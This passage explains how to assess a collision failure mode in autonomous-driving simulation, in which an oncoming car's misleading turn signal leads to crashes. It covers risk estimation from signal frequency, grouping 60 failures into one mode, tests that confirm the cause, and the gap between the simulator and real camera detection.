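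The rule "the oncoming driver switches the turn signal in the first step" is a candidate for the triggering condition. Almost every run that satisfied it ended in a collision, but to estimate the risk, the assessor also needs to know how often drivers signal misleadingly. If a fleet met 10,000 oncoming cars a day in this exact situation, the experimenters' assumed probability of 0.001 would imply about ten collisions a day. If the measured probability were one in a million, the same fleet would have about one collision every 100 days. The assessor's decision might differ between these cases, even though the rule is equally accurate in both.

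Grouping similar failures would help with coverage. Suppose a search over many starting positions found 60 collisions after misleading signals, at speeds from 15 to 25 metres per second. The developer could report one failure mode with a known speed range instead of 60 separate crashes, and the assessor could ask what happens at 14 and 26 metres per second. Grouping the collisions would not by itself prove that all 60 had the same cause.

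To confirm the cause, an engineer could rerun the collisions with the turn signal off, and then with it on but with a prediction module that ignores it. If the car waited both times, the evidence would point to how the software uses signals. The developer could then change the software and show that it passes the original 60 tests, new tests in the same range, and tests of ordinary turns in which drivers signal correctly. The ordinary turns would show whether the repaired car now waits for everyone and blocks the junction.

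All this evidence would still come from a simulator. Corso and Kochenderfer's simulator passed the signal's state directly to the car, whereas a real car has to detect a small flashing light with its camera, perhaps in bright sunlight. It might miss the misleading signal and wait safely, or miss a correct one and make a different mistake. A few runs on a track, with a remotely controlled target in place of the oncoming car, could show which happens.
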